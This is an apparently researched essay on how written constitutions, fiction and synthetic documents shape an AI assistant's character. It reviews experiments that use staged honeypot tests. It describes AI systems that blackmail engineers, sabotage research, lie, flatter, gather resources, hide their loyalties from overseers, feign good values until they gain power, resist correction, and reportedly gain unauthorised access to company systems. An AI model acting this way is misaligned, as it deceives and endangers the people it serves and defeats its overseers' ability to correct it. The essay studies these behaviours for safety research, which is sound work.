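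If the persona selection model is correct, people can supply the Assistant's values without supplying its abilities. Marks and colleagues imagine a character in a story who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known the boiling point. Marks and colleagues think that many of the Assistant's strange mistakes, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry", happen because the model, like the mistaken author, can't write the character any better. A more capable model should then be able to write a more capable Assistant with the same values. Vinge's Law would limit the Assistant to the model's abilities, but the people who described its values could be much less clever than either. Deep Blue's builders likewise supplied only the goal, though winning at chess is far easier to define than good character.

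Developers cannot rely on existing characters for everything. Few characters in novels are comfortable with being switched off or modified, and hardly any have to cooperate with thousands of copies of themselves. Marks and colleagues therefore see Claude's constitution partly as an attempt to create a new kind of character, which post-training then draws out.

### Upbringing and law

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who helped write the constitution, explained why it relies on judgement in a talk at Yale Law School in March 2026, speaking for himself and not for Anthropic. He said that philosophers often try to turn moral common sense into rules, and that people who follow those rules can do worse than if they had trusted their intuitions. A language model has learned much of the same common sense from human writing, so strict rules can in effect make it stupider. The constitution also includes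 reasons for its instructions, and Carlsmith thinks that a model that understands the intention behind an instruction will apply it more sensibly in new cases.

He distinguishes two ways an AI could follow such a document. It could treat the constitution as law and keep checking what the text requires, or it could have the character the text describes and be honest without consulting the text, much as people whose parents taught them honesty don't consult their parents before every conversation. Anthropic mostly aims for character. An AI that treated the text as law would be easier to correct, because its behaviour should change whenever its authors amended the text. But it would also commit murder if someone amended the text to require it, and the persona selection model gives a reason to ask what sort of person would be that loyal to a document.

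Anthropic hopes that the character described in Claude's constitution will surpass its authors in some respects. It doesn't want its own mistakes to limit Claude's ethics. Where Claude comes to "see further and more truly" than people do, Anthropic hopes Claude will use legitimate dialogue and argument to help them see further too.

Claude helps write and grade the training examples, so it already has a large part in deciding what the constitution means. Carlsmith says that when the text asks for an ethical AI, "ethical" in some sense means what Claude takes it to mean while doing this work. This is an advantage if Claude understands the word better than the constitution's authors could define it. But if Claude's understanding is slightly wrong, the examples may pass the error on to the next model, and the authors may not notice because the constitution's wording hasn't changed.

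### The parts nobody wrote

In *the void*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2025) argued that developers had left most of the Assistant unwritten. The developers asked for a character who was helpful, honest and harmless, and the model had to guess the rest, partly from whatever people had said about AI systems. In a reply to readers, nostalgebraist wrote that most of the Assistant's noticeable qualities came either from early human choices, perhaps thoughtless ones, or from the model's attempts to fill in what nobody had specified.

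As a remedy, nostalgebraist proposes writing the character in full, telling it honestly that people made it, and letting its helpfulness follow from who it is. If a person kept announcing that they had been brought up to be "harmless", others would worry about how they had been raised. A fully written character might refuse a bad request as predictably as a friend would, because everyone who knew it would know it wouldn't do such a thing. For the same reason, nostalgebraist objects to training personality separately from safety. All training on the Assistant's replies creates some character, even if no one has thought about what that character should be.

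One reader proposed testing this diagnosis by training a model to imitate Abraham Lincoln, scoring each reply by how well it fits what Lincoln wrote. Lincoln was a coherent person, so if an invented character had faults that the Lincoln model lacked, poor writing would be a likely cause.

Claude's constitution is a much fuller description than the early ones, so it matters more whose idea of a good person it contains. Another reader of *the void* would have liked a favourite novelist to write the character, but knew someone who disliked that novelist's idea of utopia. This reader was uneasy about imposing one person's outlook on everybody, and suspected that developers had kept the early descriptions thin out of a similar unease, feeling entitled to rule out obviously bad behaviour but less entitled to say what a good person is like.

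### No example to copy

Some writers accept that characters work well for present systems but expect them to fail for a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than any human. *Motivating Alignment of LLM-Powered Agents*, an online essay that predates the persona selection model, argues that language models learn to imitate people and that people are safe only as allies. According to the essay, people cooperate with others of roughly equal power, especially when there are wages and a police force, but those given absolute power for many years have an abysmal record.

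The essay expresses this as a ratio of how much an agent cares about someone else to how much it cares about itself. Evolution would suggest a ratio of about 0.5 for a parent, child or sibling, other things being equal. For an AI much more capable than people, the essay considers only complete selflessness clearly safe, which means a denominator of zero. It suggests having the model play a wise old grandparent who dotes on every living person, but says that most people can't love more than about 150 others. An author will therefore find few examples of such a character in human writing.

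Selflessness may also be the wrong thing to ask for, because a powerful agent that wants nothing for itself can still be badly wrong about what other people need. Ivan's Grand Inquisitor burns heretics, and he believes he has sacrificed his own happiness for the good of mankind.

Bostock, in *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026), accepts the persona selection model for the sake of argument but concludes that using personas to make artificial superintelligence (ASI) safe would still fail. The post compares a language model to a betting market in which each trader has a different method of predicting text. Pretraining enriches the traders who predict human writing well. Some of these traders already know how helpful people talk, so developers can teach the model to be helpful with relatively few examples. Training only has to move money to those traders from the ones who predict rude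 replies. No trader has grown rich by predicting a kind superintelligence, because no superintelligence wrote any of the pretraining text.

Human kindness is enough for many decisions. If a baby is between Claude's robot body and the coffee machine, a friendly Claude won't think of kicking the baby aside, or will reject the idea when it considers the result. But a superintelligence would understand the world through concepts that people don't have. Bostock illustrates this with nonsense words, asking what a virtuous Claude of 2026 would think about "plorking" humanity's "greenge". The character has no opinion, so the system has to extend the character's values somehow.

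People also extend their values as they learn more. In Bostock's tentative account, a person has a picture of how the world is and another of how it should be, and adjusts each as the other changes. Rewarding a model for correct answers to programming and maths problems is a very different process, so Bostock expects it to produce different values, since two such different processes probably wouldn't arrive at the same values by chance.

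The comparison makes the argument look stronger than it is. The two shots are unrelated, whereas Claude learned its present values from human writing. Its values may drift far from there, but somebody has to show that they will. A commenter also pointed out that people who made themselves superintelligent would have no kind superintelligence to copy either. Bostock's argument therefore depends on showing that this kind of training preserves values worse than the ways people would choose to grow.

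Other readers answered that fiction does contain kind superintelligences, such as the machines that run the Culture in Iain Banks's novels. The reply, close to Vinge's Law, was that Banks wrote those machines' words, so a model that learns to imitate them learns what Banks thought a superintelligence would say. But the hopeful view only needs fiction to supply the values, and Banks could write those without being superintelligent.

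Much therefore depends on whether values learned from familiar cases determine what to do in unfamiliar ones. Suppose that someone in 1785 had trained an AI on the moral opinions of decent people. Nearly every example would have fitted both "don't hurt people without a good reason" and "condemn what respectable people condemn". The two rules conflict over sex between men, and the examples might not have shown which one the AI had learned. Written reasons can help. If the AI's constitution had explained that cruelty is wrong because it causes suffering, a capable reader could have concluded from that, as Bentham did, that sex between men should not be punished. The constitution's authors would probably have been horrified by this conclusion, and might have rewritten the passage to prevent it.

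Since human writing contains trustworthy characters of roughly human ability, some of Bostock's commenters would avoid the large leap by training AI researchers like them and letting those researchers work out the next step. Each generation would then have to judge whether its successor was as good as it seemed, just as readers have to judge sages. But judging someone slightly wiser than oneself may be much easier than judging someone far wiser.

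### Whether the character is in charge

Even a very good Assistant would be a poor guide if something else in the model made the decisions. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. The model might be like a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction, which wears the Assistant as a mask and has its own goals. It might instead be like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a program and has no goals. Or post-training might have given the model a simple switch that selects which character to play.

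They use an invented example to show how switching between characters could cause trouble. A model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it might learn to play Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it plays Bob, who doesn't know the answer, the system deceives the user even though neither character is dishonest. Improving Alice's honesty would not help, because she never gets the question, and an investigator who looked for a lying character wouldn't find one.

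A story can also end badly without its hero planning it, as Hamlet's does. Marks and colleagues imagine a model writing the Assistant into a plot like that of the television series *Breaking Bad*, in which the Assistant is truly helpful, with no plan to go wrong, until something corrupts it.

The evidence on what controls the model is mixed. When researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual conversation formatting, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file. That counts against a hidden agent with steady purposes, which would presumably keep them without the formatting. In another test, a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin toss will decide whether it solves a probability problem or helps someone poison a city's water. The researchers had the model finish the *user's* sentence, saying how the coin had landed. It chose the result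 that led to the probability problem 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. In many variations of the test, the same model before post-training usually gave the two results about equal chances.

The Assistant's preferences can influence words that the Assistant isn't speaking. The whole model may have acquired those preferences, or some of the Assistant's traits may have leaked into the other characters it plays. A leak would help an author who had written good traits, because those traits would affect more of what the model does. Marks and colleagues don't think these observations settle the question.

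### What further training does to the character

Developers now do much of their post-training by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes whatever worked more likely. Programs trained this way from scratch have learned superhuman chess without imitating anyone, so an AI can pursue goals without playing a character. Marks and colleagues still expect language models to pursue goals mainly through characters, because a model that can already simulate people with goals has little reason to develop a separate mechanism, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses in different animals. They worry that heavier training could make the persona selection model less accurate, but wrote in February 2026 that they had not noticed this during 2025, though they had not measured it. Two months later, nostalgebraist wrote, also without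 measurements, that assistant characters seemed increasingly incoherent, in a post whose title called these "some subjective observations".

Commenting on the persona selection model, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, said that heavy reinforcement learning could distort an AI's existing character without replacing it. In the scenario, developers train an AI to be helpful, harmless and honest, then train it intensively to complete long tasks. The AI's understanding of "honest" gradually changes until it no longer counts a convenient turn of phrase as a lie. It also decides that it may lie when a task requires it, because it is supposed to be helpful as well as honest. It begins gathering resources and flattering people in order to help, and eventually does these things for their own sake.

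Marks asked whether these goals belonged to the Assistant or to the underlying model. Kokotajlo said they belonged to the Assistant, though he thought so much training would blur the distinction. This failure may be the hardest for an author to notice, because the character can keep describing itself in the author's words.

Another argument for distortion came up in the discussion of Bostock's post. Suppose a model's reasoning varies around the level of an extremely clever person. Its best attempts are beyond anything in human writing, so the parts of the model that imitate people probably contribute less to them than to its worse attempts. Rewarding the best attempts would weaken those parts, and might weaken the human character too. An opponent replied that training on maths and code mainly builds skill in those subjects, which brings no goals of its own, and that it still rewards the model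 for doing what the user asked.

A different commenter suggested that reinforcement learning only selects lucky attempts by the existing character, so if that character is decent, its best attempts should be too. This is less reassuring over many rounds of selection than over one, because small changes can add up. Breeders turned wolves into lapdogs by choosing only among pups that had been born.

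Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, commented on nostalgebraist's essay that post-training would affect a model's character far more than whatever the model had learned from people's worries about bad AI. He imagined a model that could become either a good character or a bad one. More writing about dangerous AI might shift the odds by a couple of bits, and two bits would turn even odds into 4 to 1 in favour of the bad character. But he argued that post-training applies pressure many orders of magnitude stronger.

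The objection to this is that training can favour one character over another only if they behave differently during training. In terms of probability,

odds after training = odds before training × (chance that the good character gives the trained replies ÷ chance that the bad one does).

If a bad character behaves perfectly until it has power, the two chances are equal and their ratio is 1. Odds of 4 to 1 then stay at 4 to 1, however long the training lasts. Real training isn't this simple, because keeping up a pretence might take a model some effort, and training could then discourage it. But the calculation explains how Hubinger could be right about most bad characters while an early influence still decided between the good character and a bad one that pretends to be good until it has power.

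### Writing in acceptance of correction

Authors who doubt their own work can write a character who lets people correct it. Claude's constitution calls this safety and gives it a higher priority than the rest of Claude's ethics. It asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee it, retrain it or shut it down. Carlsmith distinguishes this from obedience and compares it to conscientious objection. Claude may protest, and may refuse to help even Anthropic with something wrong, but it may not sabotage its own training or escape.

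Claude's authors can believe that it is wiser than they are and still have reason to want it to accept correction. Suppose they disagree with Claude about something important, and Claude has a probability *p* of being right. If it resists correction successfully, the world gains *b* when Claude is right and loses *h* when it is wrong. Resistance does more good than harm on average only if *pb* > (1 − *p*)*h*, which means *p* must exceed *h*/(*b* + *h*). If the possible loss is nine times the possible gain, Claude has to be right more than 90% of the time. Its authors could expect it to be right in 80% of such disagreements and still want it to accept correction. The loss is likely to be larger than the gain, because an AI that wrongly resists correction may also prevent people from correcting it later, whereas people who wrongly correct a wise AI can still change their minds.

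The constitution acknowledges that this rules out resistance even when resistance would be right. It accepts this drawback because nobody can yet check an AI's motives well enough to know when it would be right.

Conscientious objection has risks too. Carlsmith points out that if AI systems eventually do most of the work in an economy, they could shut down institutions just by refusing to work. Stopping in the middle of a task can also be dangerous. The right to object may itself be fragile. Bostock predicts that if a future Claude refused to work for Anthropic on principle, the company would retrain it.

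Accepting correction is also a written trait, so further training could distort it like any other. It may be less stable than most because it can conflict with the character's other values. Carlsmith sees a similar tension in the absolute rule against helping to make biological weapons, which Claude must keep even if breaking it would prevent a hundred worse weapons. Anyone who cares enough to refuse presumably cares about the people such weapons would kill, and may come to want to stop others from making them. A character who cares about doing right likewise has a reason to resist a correction it thinks is wrong.

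Training the Assistant to say that it doesn't mind correction may not solve this. Marks and colleagues warn that if developers train an Assistant to deny a feeling that the model would expect such a character to have, the model may infer that the Assistant is hiding resentment. Authors would have to write a character who is at ease with correction for reasons that a much more capable mind would still find good. One such reason is that Claude can't fully check its own values either, because any mistakes training left in them would also affect its judgement of them.

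If the character is wiser than its authors, they will sometimes correct it where it was right. An AI in 1785 that had reached Bentham's conclusion could have refused to help prosecute anyone and explained why. Its overseers could have decided that the argument was wicked and retrained the AI until it agreed with them. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of the models it has used widely, so people who later had second thoughts could at least run the old version and ask it again.

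## What training on stories and documents about good AI has changed

Hubinger guessed that people's writing about dangerous AI might shift the odds of a bad character by a couple of bits, but he had no measurements. Researchers have since trained models on new text about AI, some of it fiction, and compared them with models trained without it.

### Changing what a model reads about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained language models from scratch so that they could control the text about AI in each one's training data. The models were small by current standards, with 6.9 billion adjustable settings, and each was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments). One model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed most discussion of AI, along with hostile fictional machines such as HAL 9000. Two more were trained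 on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems face high-stakes choices. The AI systems choose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

The researchers tested the models with 4,174 questions that each offered a good action and a bad one. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either make it follow the developers' specification or make it loyal to the AI's own values and hide this from the people who check it. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from blog posts, podcasts and textbooks about AI safety. Other language models then wrote the synthetic documents based on 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 of each kind per question. The researchers held back the remaining 1,503 questions to see whether the effect would reach situations the documents didn't cover. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

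| Text about AI in pretraining | Covered questions | Held-back questions | Covered questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Documents about bad AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Documents about good AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The documents about good AI made a large difference, even on the held-back questions, and helped much more than removing text about AI. Tice and colleagues suggest that the model trained on little text about AI had very few examples of an AI in such a situation to learn from, so it hadn't learned what was wrong with the bad action.

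Before post-training, the documents about good AI cut the odds of a bad choice from 45:55 to 9:91, a factor of about eight, or 3 bits in Hubinger's terms. After both models had the same post-training, the difference was still a factor of about five, or a little over 2 bits. The documents about bad AI had shifted the odds by only a third of a bit before post-training. The comparison is rough because these are the odds of picking a bad answer, not of having a bad character, but Hubinger's guess about size looks reasonable.

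He also thought that post-training was many orders of magnitude stronger than such influences, but in this experiment it moved the ordinary model by less than one bit. The effect was probably this small because the safety examples were mostly about refusing harmful requests and the post-training included no reinforcement learning. OLMo-2, a published model of similar size that had read none of these documents, chose the bad action only 8% of the time under the same conditions as the last column, so documents about good AI are evidently not the only way to get a low score.

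The 21% in the table is surprising, because it means that a model trained on millions of accounts of AI behaving badly did better after post-training than one trained only on ordinary text. Perhaps the first model had learned to recognise bad behaviour, which made that behaviour easier to discourage in post-training. Timing also matters, because a model given the same kind of documents only in the last 1% of pretraining did worse than the ordinary one, at 43%.

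OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* follows up this work. According to online discussion of it, the training brought gains in ordinary chat, but no broad improvement in tests where a model carries out tasks and could secretly work against its overseers. In most settings, documents about bad AI reportedly helped as much as documents about good AI. If that is right, the admirable character may matter less than the documents' subject. A model that has read a lot about deception and shutdown, in documents about good or bad AI, may be better at recognising such situations and at applying to them what it learns later.

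These scores cannot show that the documents made a model wise, because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both the questions and the right answers, drawing on dangers that writers on AI safety had already described. If a model had understood a question better than Claude did, as Bentham understood some questions better than the lawmakers of his time, and had answered differently, the test would have counted its answer as a fault. The fall from 45% to 9% therefore shows only that the models made fewer of the faults people already recognised. The documents also hardly changed the models' scores on a standard questionnaire about traits such as openness and agreeableness, so the models seem to have learned what an AI does in a crisis without gaining a new personality.

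### Stories and documents

Tice and colleagues found that training on two kinds of story worked much less well than training on documents written around a list of dangers, though a novelist would probably expect the opposite. For the first kind, they had AI characters written into 5,219 out-of-copyright works of fiction. In one, Huckleberry Finn has a happy and steadfast AI companion. The second kind consisted of 28,872 new stories about a virtuous being with an unfamiliar name. When told that it was this being, the model trained on these stories did better than one trained on ordinary web text. But its pretraining had also left out most ordinary discussion of AI, which improves the score by itself.

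The researchers offer several explanations for why the documents did better than the stories. Much of the text in fiction is about scenery, plot and other people, so a model reads less about the AI per page. The stories were also mostly about everyday matters, and a small model may not be able to work out from a story about a loyal friend what an AI should do about its own replacement. Finally, the documents closely resembled the test, which Tice and colleagues say may be the main reason they did better. That resemblance makes the test a poor way to judge which kind of training is better overall.

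Kutasov and colleagues had more success with stories. To stop Claude models from blackmailing engineers in staged tests, they trained models on a mixture of fiction and documents about Claude's constitution. With a large mixture, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. They compared models trained with and without about 12,000 of the stories to find out what the fiction contributed. Adding the stories, none specifically about blackmail, reduced blackmail and other bad behaviour in staged tests by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

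To produce the documents, Claude listed about a hundred types, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, then divided them into several thousand narrower ones. One might be a French podcast known for doubting that AI is progressing quickly. Claude wrote documents of each type, and a fresh copy of Claude revised them. The instructions asked for some documents that were neutral about the constitution or critical of it, but did not allow any that showed Claude acting against it. The most useful documents either imitated ordinary web pages or discussed the constitution freely, as a student might in an essay on a country's constitution.

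Kutasov and colleagues also turned the same material into conversations in which a user asks the Assistant about its values. The models learned the constitution's contents better from documents than from these conversations. The researchers suspect that a model used to learning facts from documents treats the constitution's contents as facts too. From a conversation, it may learn only that the Assistant makes confident claims about itself.

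The stories' narrators described the AI's inner life, including how it set boundaries, dealt with self-criticism and stayed calm in hard conversations, because the researchers wanted to show the reasons for its actions as well as the actions. They thought a character with good mental health would cope better in new situations. They don't know whether this approach was necessary, and say that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have worked as well.

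The two groups' results are hard to compare. Kutasov and colleagues used larger models and combined the stories with documents about who Claude is. Many of their stories were about conversations with users, which take up much of the Assistant's time. In the stories Tice and colleagues used, the AI was often a minor character. Any of these differences might explain why the stories helped in one experiment and did little in the other.

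An earlier and smaller set of stories came closer to what Vinge thought impossible. The researchers showed a pretrained model the constitution, told it that Anthropic had asked Claude for fiction about *superintelligent* AI, and gave it a title. The model could not supply a superintelligent character's ideas, but training on the stories still reduced bad behaviour in the staged tests. This is presumably because a character can decline to betray people without having ideas beyond the author's.

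A model can refrain from blackmailing an engineer without being wiser than the people who wrote the test. Even after training on the best mixture of stories and documents, models blackmailed the engineer in about one test in five, though Anthropic combines this method with others in the models it releases.

### Which characters a model takes after

In all of these experiments, developers hoped a model would take after a good AI character. *Story Imprinting* (2026) shows that models also take after human characters, and can pick up traits that appear in only a small share of the stories. The researchers trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 very short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of the stories, the person asking becomes insulting, and the adviser stays friendly but starts to give subtly harmful advice. Another model then played users who wanted help with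 topics not covered in the stories. GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user became rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. When trained only on harmless stories, it gave harmful advice to rude users less than 1% of the time.

A developer who tested the model only with polite users would have found nothing wrong. This matters for anyone who writes an admirable character with a blind spot. In The Brothers Karamazov, a girl asks Alyosha whether Jews murder children, and he says he doesn't know. His answer takes up a line or two of a very long novel. A model trained on many stories about someone like Alyosha might learn to be kind and also to give that answer when the subject comes up. The danger may be smaller in ordinary training, where stories are mixed with much other text. When the researchers tried such mixtures, some simple habits survived, but in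 one set of experiments the characters had much less influence.

Another experiment separates showing from telling more cleanly than a novel could. The researchers wrote stories in which one character helps another with a spreadsheet and gives good advice. The character never mentions liking or disliking the work, but the narrator describes them typing eagerly or reluctantly. The researchers trained Kimi-K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on these stories, then asked it to choose between spreadsheet work and comforting someone. It chose the spreadsheet 66% of the time after stories in which the characters seemed to enjoy spreadsheets, 16% after stories in which they seemed to dislike them, and 43% after stories with neutral descriptions. Training on the stories in which characters seemed to enjoy spreadsheets also increased the model's preference for logic puzzles, which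 the stories never mentioned.

A model can learn a trait from a story that shows it without stating it, and can then apply that trait to something new. This is encouraging for an author who can show good judgement but can't state it as a rule. But the model may also learn traits the author didn't realise the story showed.

Models also become more like some characters than others. The researchers trained Kimi-K2.6 on stories about both helpful and dismissive advisers. In half of the experiments, the helpful advisers started talking about bees when told not to do something, and the dismissive ones started talking about crows. In the other half, the researchers swapped the animals. After training, the Assistant picked up the helpful advisers' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive advisers' in about 10%. The preference reversed when the researchers instructed it to be dismissive,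 so it had learned both habits and associated each with a kind of person.

Resemblance can also have unintended effects. In another set of stories, the advisers differed only in the university named on their mugs, sweatshirts and diplomas. GPT-4.1 adopted the habits of advisers from places such as Yale and MIT 50% of the time, and those of advisers from less famous universities 22% of the time. The researchers then had characters argue about whether to put future generations or people alive today first. GPT-4.1 favoured future generations in 55% of its answers to open questions when the characters from famous universities did, and in 21% when those characters favoured people alive today.

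That last result is awkward for anyone who hopes to teach a model wisdom through stories. Goldman allowed laypeople to consider credentials when they can't judge an argument, but these characters' universities had nothing to do with the merits of their views. The researchers suspect that the model may represent the Assistant as the kind of person who went to Yale, and so give more weight to how such people behave, rather than defer to prestige. Either way, the model's preference depended on who held the position, so the method would have taught a bad position as readily as a good one.

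If models take after characters who resemble the Assistant, an exalted character may influence them less than a modest one, though *Story Imprinting* didn't test this inference. Zosima receives pilgrims in a monastery and requires a novice's complete obedience, which is very different from answering strangers' questions. Mr Knightley is much closer to the Assistant because he gives Emma unwelcome advice politely and for her own good. If the inference is right, stories about an AI that handles an angry customer well would be more useful to a developer than stories about one that governs a galaxy.

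There are also reasons to doubt the inference. The grander characters, those from famous universities, had more influence. In preliminary experiments, AI characters did not have significantly more influence than human ones, so being an AI, like the Assistant, may not matter much. Perhaps the character's manner and role matter instead. A superintelligence that patiently helped someone with a spreadsheet might then influence the Assistant at least as much as an ordinary colleague would.

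### Early training and late training

The Assistant usually appears only in post-training, after a model has trained on almost all of its text. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, introduced the character at the start of pretraining. They chose about 10% of their pretraining documents, some harmful and some ordinary, and inserted a comment at a random point in each. In the comment, the future assistant reacts in the first person to the preceding text, guided by a constitution. The comments were a few sentences long and made up about half a percent of the training text.

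The researchers tested the models on moral dilemmas that the training didn't target. In one, an AI discovers that someone fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug, and it can either report this or hide it so that patients can keep taking the drug. A 3-billion-parameter model that read the comments throughout pretraining scored 18 percentage points higher on these dilemmas than one that never read them. A model that read them only at the end of pretraining did no better than one that never did. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on a fifth as much text, reading the comments from the start raised the score by only about 2 points.

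Tice and colleagues got almost the same result after post-training whether they spread the documents about good AI over the whole of pretraining or added them only in the last 1%. Minder and colleagues found an advantage in starting early. The difference may come from the tests. Tice and colleagues' documents described the kinds of choice they tested, and a short period of late training may be enough to teach those, while values that carry over to unfamiliar dilemmas may take longer to learn. But the two groups also used different kinds of text, and Minder and colleagues base their claim that the advantage of starting early grows with scale on only two sizes of model.

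Minder and colleagues rewrote their post-training conversations in the voice of the character from the comments. When they used ordinary conversations instead, much of the comments' benefit on the dilemmas disappeared. Evidently the model had learned the character but didn't reliably take the Assistant to be that character.

They also found a trace of the early character that post-training couldn't have supplied. Both the comments and the rewritten conversations cite particular articles of the constitution. For each of five articles in turn, the researchers removed every conversation that cited it. A model trained on the comments from the start still cited the missing article 21% as often, on average, as it did after full post-training, while a model trained without the comments never cited it.

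Citing an article is much easier than applying it well. The models' choices in the dilemmas are more interesting because they show which values the models favoured when two conflicted. Models that had read the comments from the start put truthfulness and justice first, while the others put learning and creativity first. Choosing between values looks more like judgement than avoiding blackmail does. But the benchmark counts hiding the drug results as deception, so the misaligned choice was defined in advance. The new priorities also resembled those of much larger models, which suggests that the small models had moved towards an existing view.

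### Whether the change lasts

Kokotajlo worried that heavy reinforcement learning would distort a good character. Kutasov and colleagues tested a milder form on four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had trained on the constitutional documents. All four received reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmless behaviour. The versions trained on the documents kept their advantage, and all of them continued to improve.

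This is good news, but training that rewards harmlessness encourages the same behavior as the documents. In Kokotajlo's scenario, training instead rewards success at long tasks, which an AI can sometimes achieve by deceiving people. Kutasov and colleagues write that they don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training encouraged cheating. Minder and colleagues did no reinforcement learning, and call its effect on their character an open problem.

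Further training can weaken a model's good behavior even when the material is harmless. Minder and colleagues trained their finished models further on chemistry teaching material. The models then complied with 20–60% of a set of harmful requests, up from about 2%, and early exposure to the character did not clearly protect them. They also did worse on the moral dilemmas, though models trained on the character from the start still did better than the others. Mixing in one safety example for every twenty chemistry examples restored most of what the models had lost. Developers may be able to preserve the character by reinforcing it from time to time, as long as they notice it weakening.

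Tice and colleagues tested whether training on documents about good AI protects a model from the effects of narrow harmful training, like the insecure code that made a model express a wish to hurt people. They found no protection, so deliberately harmful training may be harder to counteract.

A model can also behave like a good character without fully identifying with it. Kutasov and colleagues asked their models the same questions about values in two forms, "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". The answers differed, even for Claude Opus 4.5 and even when training included many good replies in Claude's voice. The researchers take this to mean that the model doesn't yet fully identify with Claude. An actor who has studied Hamlet can report Hamlet's opinions accurately without sharing them, and a model can likewise learn the constitution as a set of facts about someone else. Among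 the experimental models, however, those that knew the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, so knowing about the character seems to be related to behaving like it.

### Faults on the list and faults off it

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during testing, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026). But the company found no model pursuing a goal of its own and said that most of the models had wrongly believed the setting was simulated, according to Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations*.

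Anthropic has used the methods that Kutasov and colleagues describe on every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5. The disclosure shows the limits of a test such as the one for blackmail, which measures whether a model will do something it can see is wrong. A model that would never knowingly break into a company's systems can still do so if it is mistaken about where it is, and avoiding that takes good judgement about when to stop and check. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour that their tests don't detect. The disclosure doesn't show that the methods failed, though, because nobody knows what the same models would have done without them.

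The experiments also provide little evidence about characters in systems more capable than their authors, because the authors were mostly more capable than the systems they wrote for. Minder and colleagues had a model with 35 billion settings write comments for models with 3 billion or fewer. The models that wrote documents for Tice and colleagues included GPT-5 Mini, which is far more capable than any model with 6.9 billion settings trained on web text. *Story Imprinting* is a partial exception, because Kimi-K2 helped write the stories that trained Kimi-K2.6, a later and presumably better model in the same series. Kimi-K2.6 did pick up the characters' traits, but a trait such as disliking spreadsheets takes little insight to write.

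A more direct experiment would train a large model on stories about a good AI written by a much smaller one. Researchers could then give both models dilemmas that the small model handles badly. If the larger model handled them well, and better than an equally large model that had never read the stories, that would support the hopeful view that authors can supply the values and leave the judgement to the reader. If it repeated the small model's mistakes, the stories would have passed on their author's limits too. Someone would still have to decide which answers were mistakes, so the experiment would work best on questions to which people already have good answers.

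## Whether AI writers can write characters better than themselves

Kutasov and colleagues had a model write its own training text. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of their honeypot evaluations, staged tests in which a model could gain something by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The researchers wanted to know what kind of writing would make it behave better.

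Kutasov and colleagues first tried examples of good conduct. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios resembling the tests, each giving an AI a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. The researchers kept about 10,000 replies in which the AI didn't act unethically and trained the model on them. Misbehaviour fell only to 15%, and they were surprised that the training helped so little.

They then collected replies after telling the model, among other things, to admit when it was unsure and to object openly to unjust rules but leave final decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training, so training used only the replies. The best set of instructions reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

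The AI characters refuse to do wrong in both kinds of reply, but the replies written with the extra instructions explain the reasons more fully. In one reply written without them, an AI that assesses damaged ships considers sabotaging a rival system. It mostly discusses its goals, then rules out sabotage in a sentence. In a reply written with the instructions, an AI facing an unfair performance test could falsify the data. It explains why that would be wrong, says the test is unfair, and plans to complain through proper channels.

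### The rewritten answer

The researchers got their best result from advice conversations that Claude Sonnet 4 drafted and then rewrote while consulting the constitution. These conversations didn't resemble the tests, because the user faces the ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice. Claude first listed principles from the constitution that were relevant to the problem. For each principle, it invented situations in which someone needs help with a difficult and fairly serious matter, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated work. It revised the user's message to sound more like a real person, for instance by cutting a self-introduction. It then drafted the reply under an instruction to follow the constitution, and a new copy of the model did the final rewrite.

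In a published example, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid asks how far software should be able to act against hackers without human approval. An automated response once cut power to 47,000 customers, but attackers now exploit the delay that approval causes. The respondent asks what went wrong in the earlier incident and suggests letting the software act alone only where the effects are small and easy to reverse, but declines to name a threshold.

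Training on about 3 million tokens of this advice reduced misbehaviour in the honeypot tests to about 1%. Matching that result with examples that imitated the tests took about 85 million tokens. When the researchers left out the revision of the user's message, the rate was 2%, a difference within the margin of error. When they left out the final rewrite of the reply, the rate was 19%, which suggests that the model learned a great deal from its corrected drafts but almost nothing from its first drafts.

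In one sense, then, a model wrote a character better than itself. Claude Sonnet 4 at first did something seriously wrong in more than a fifth of the tests. It then wrote the part of a thoughtful adviser, and after being trained on what it had written, it did so in about one test in a hundred. This is better evidence than a reader's admiration because the tests measure what the model did.

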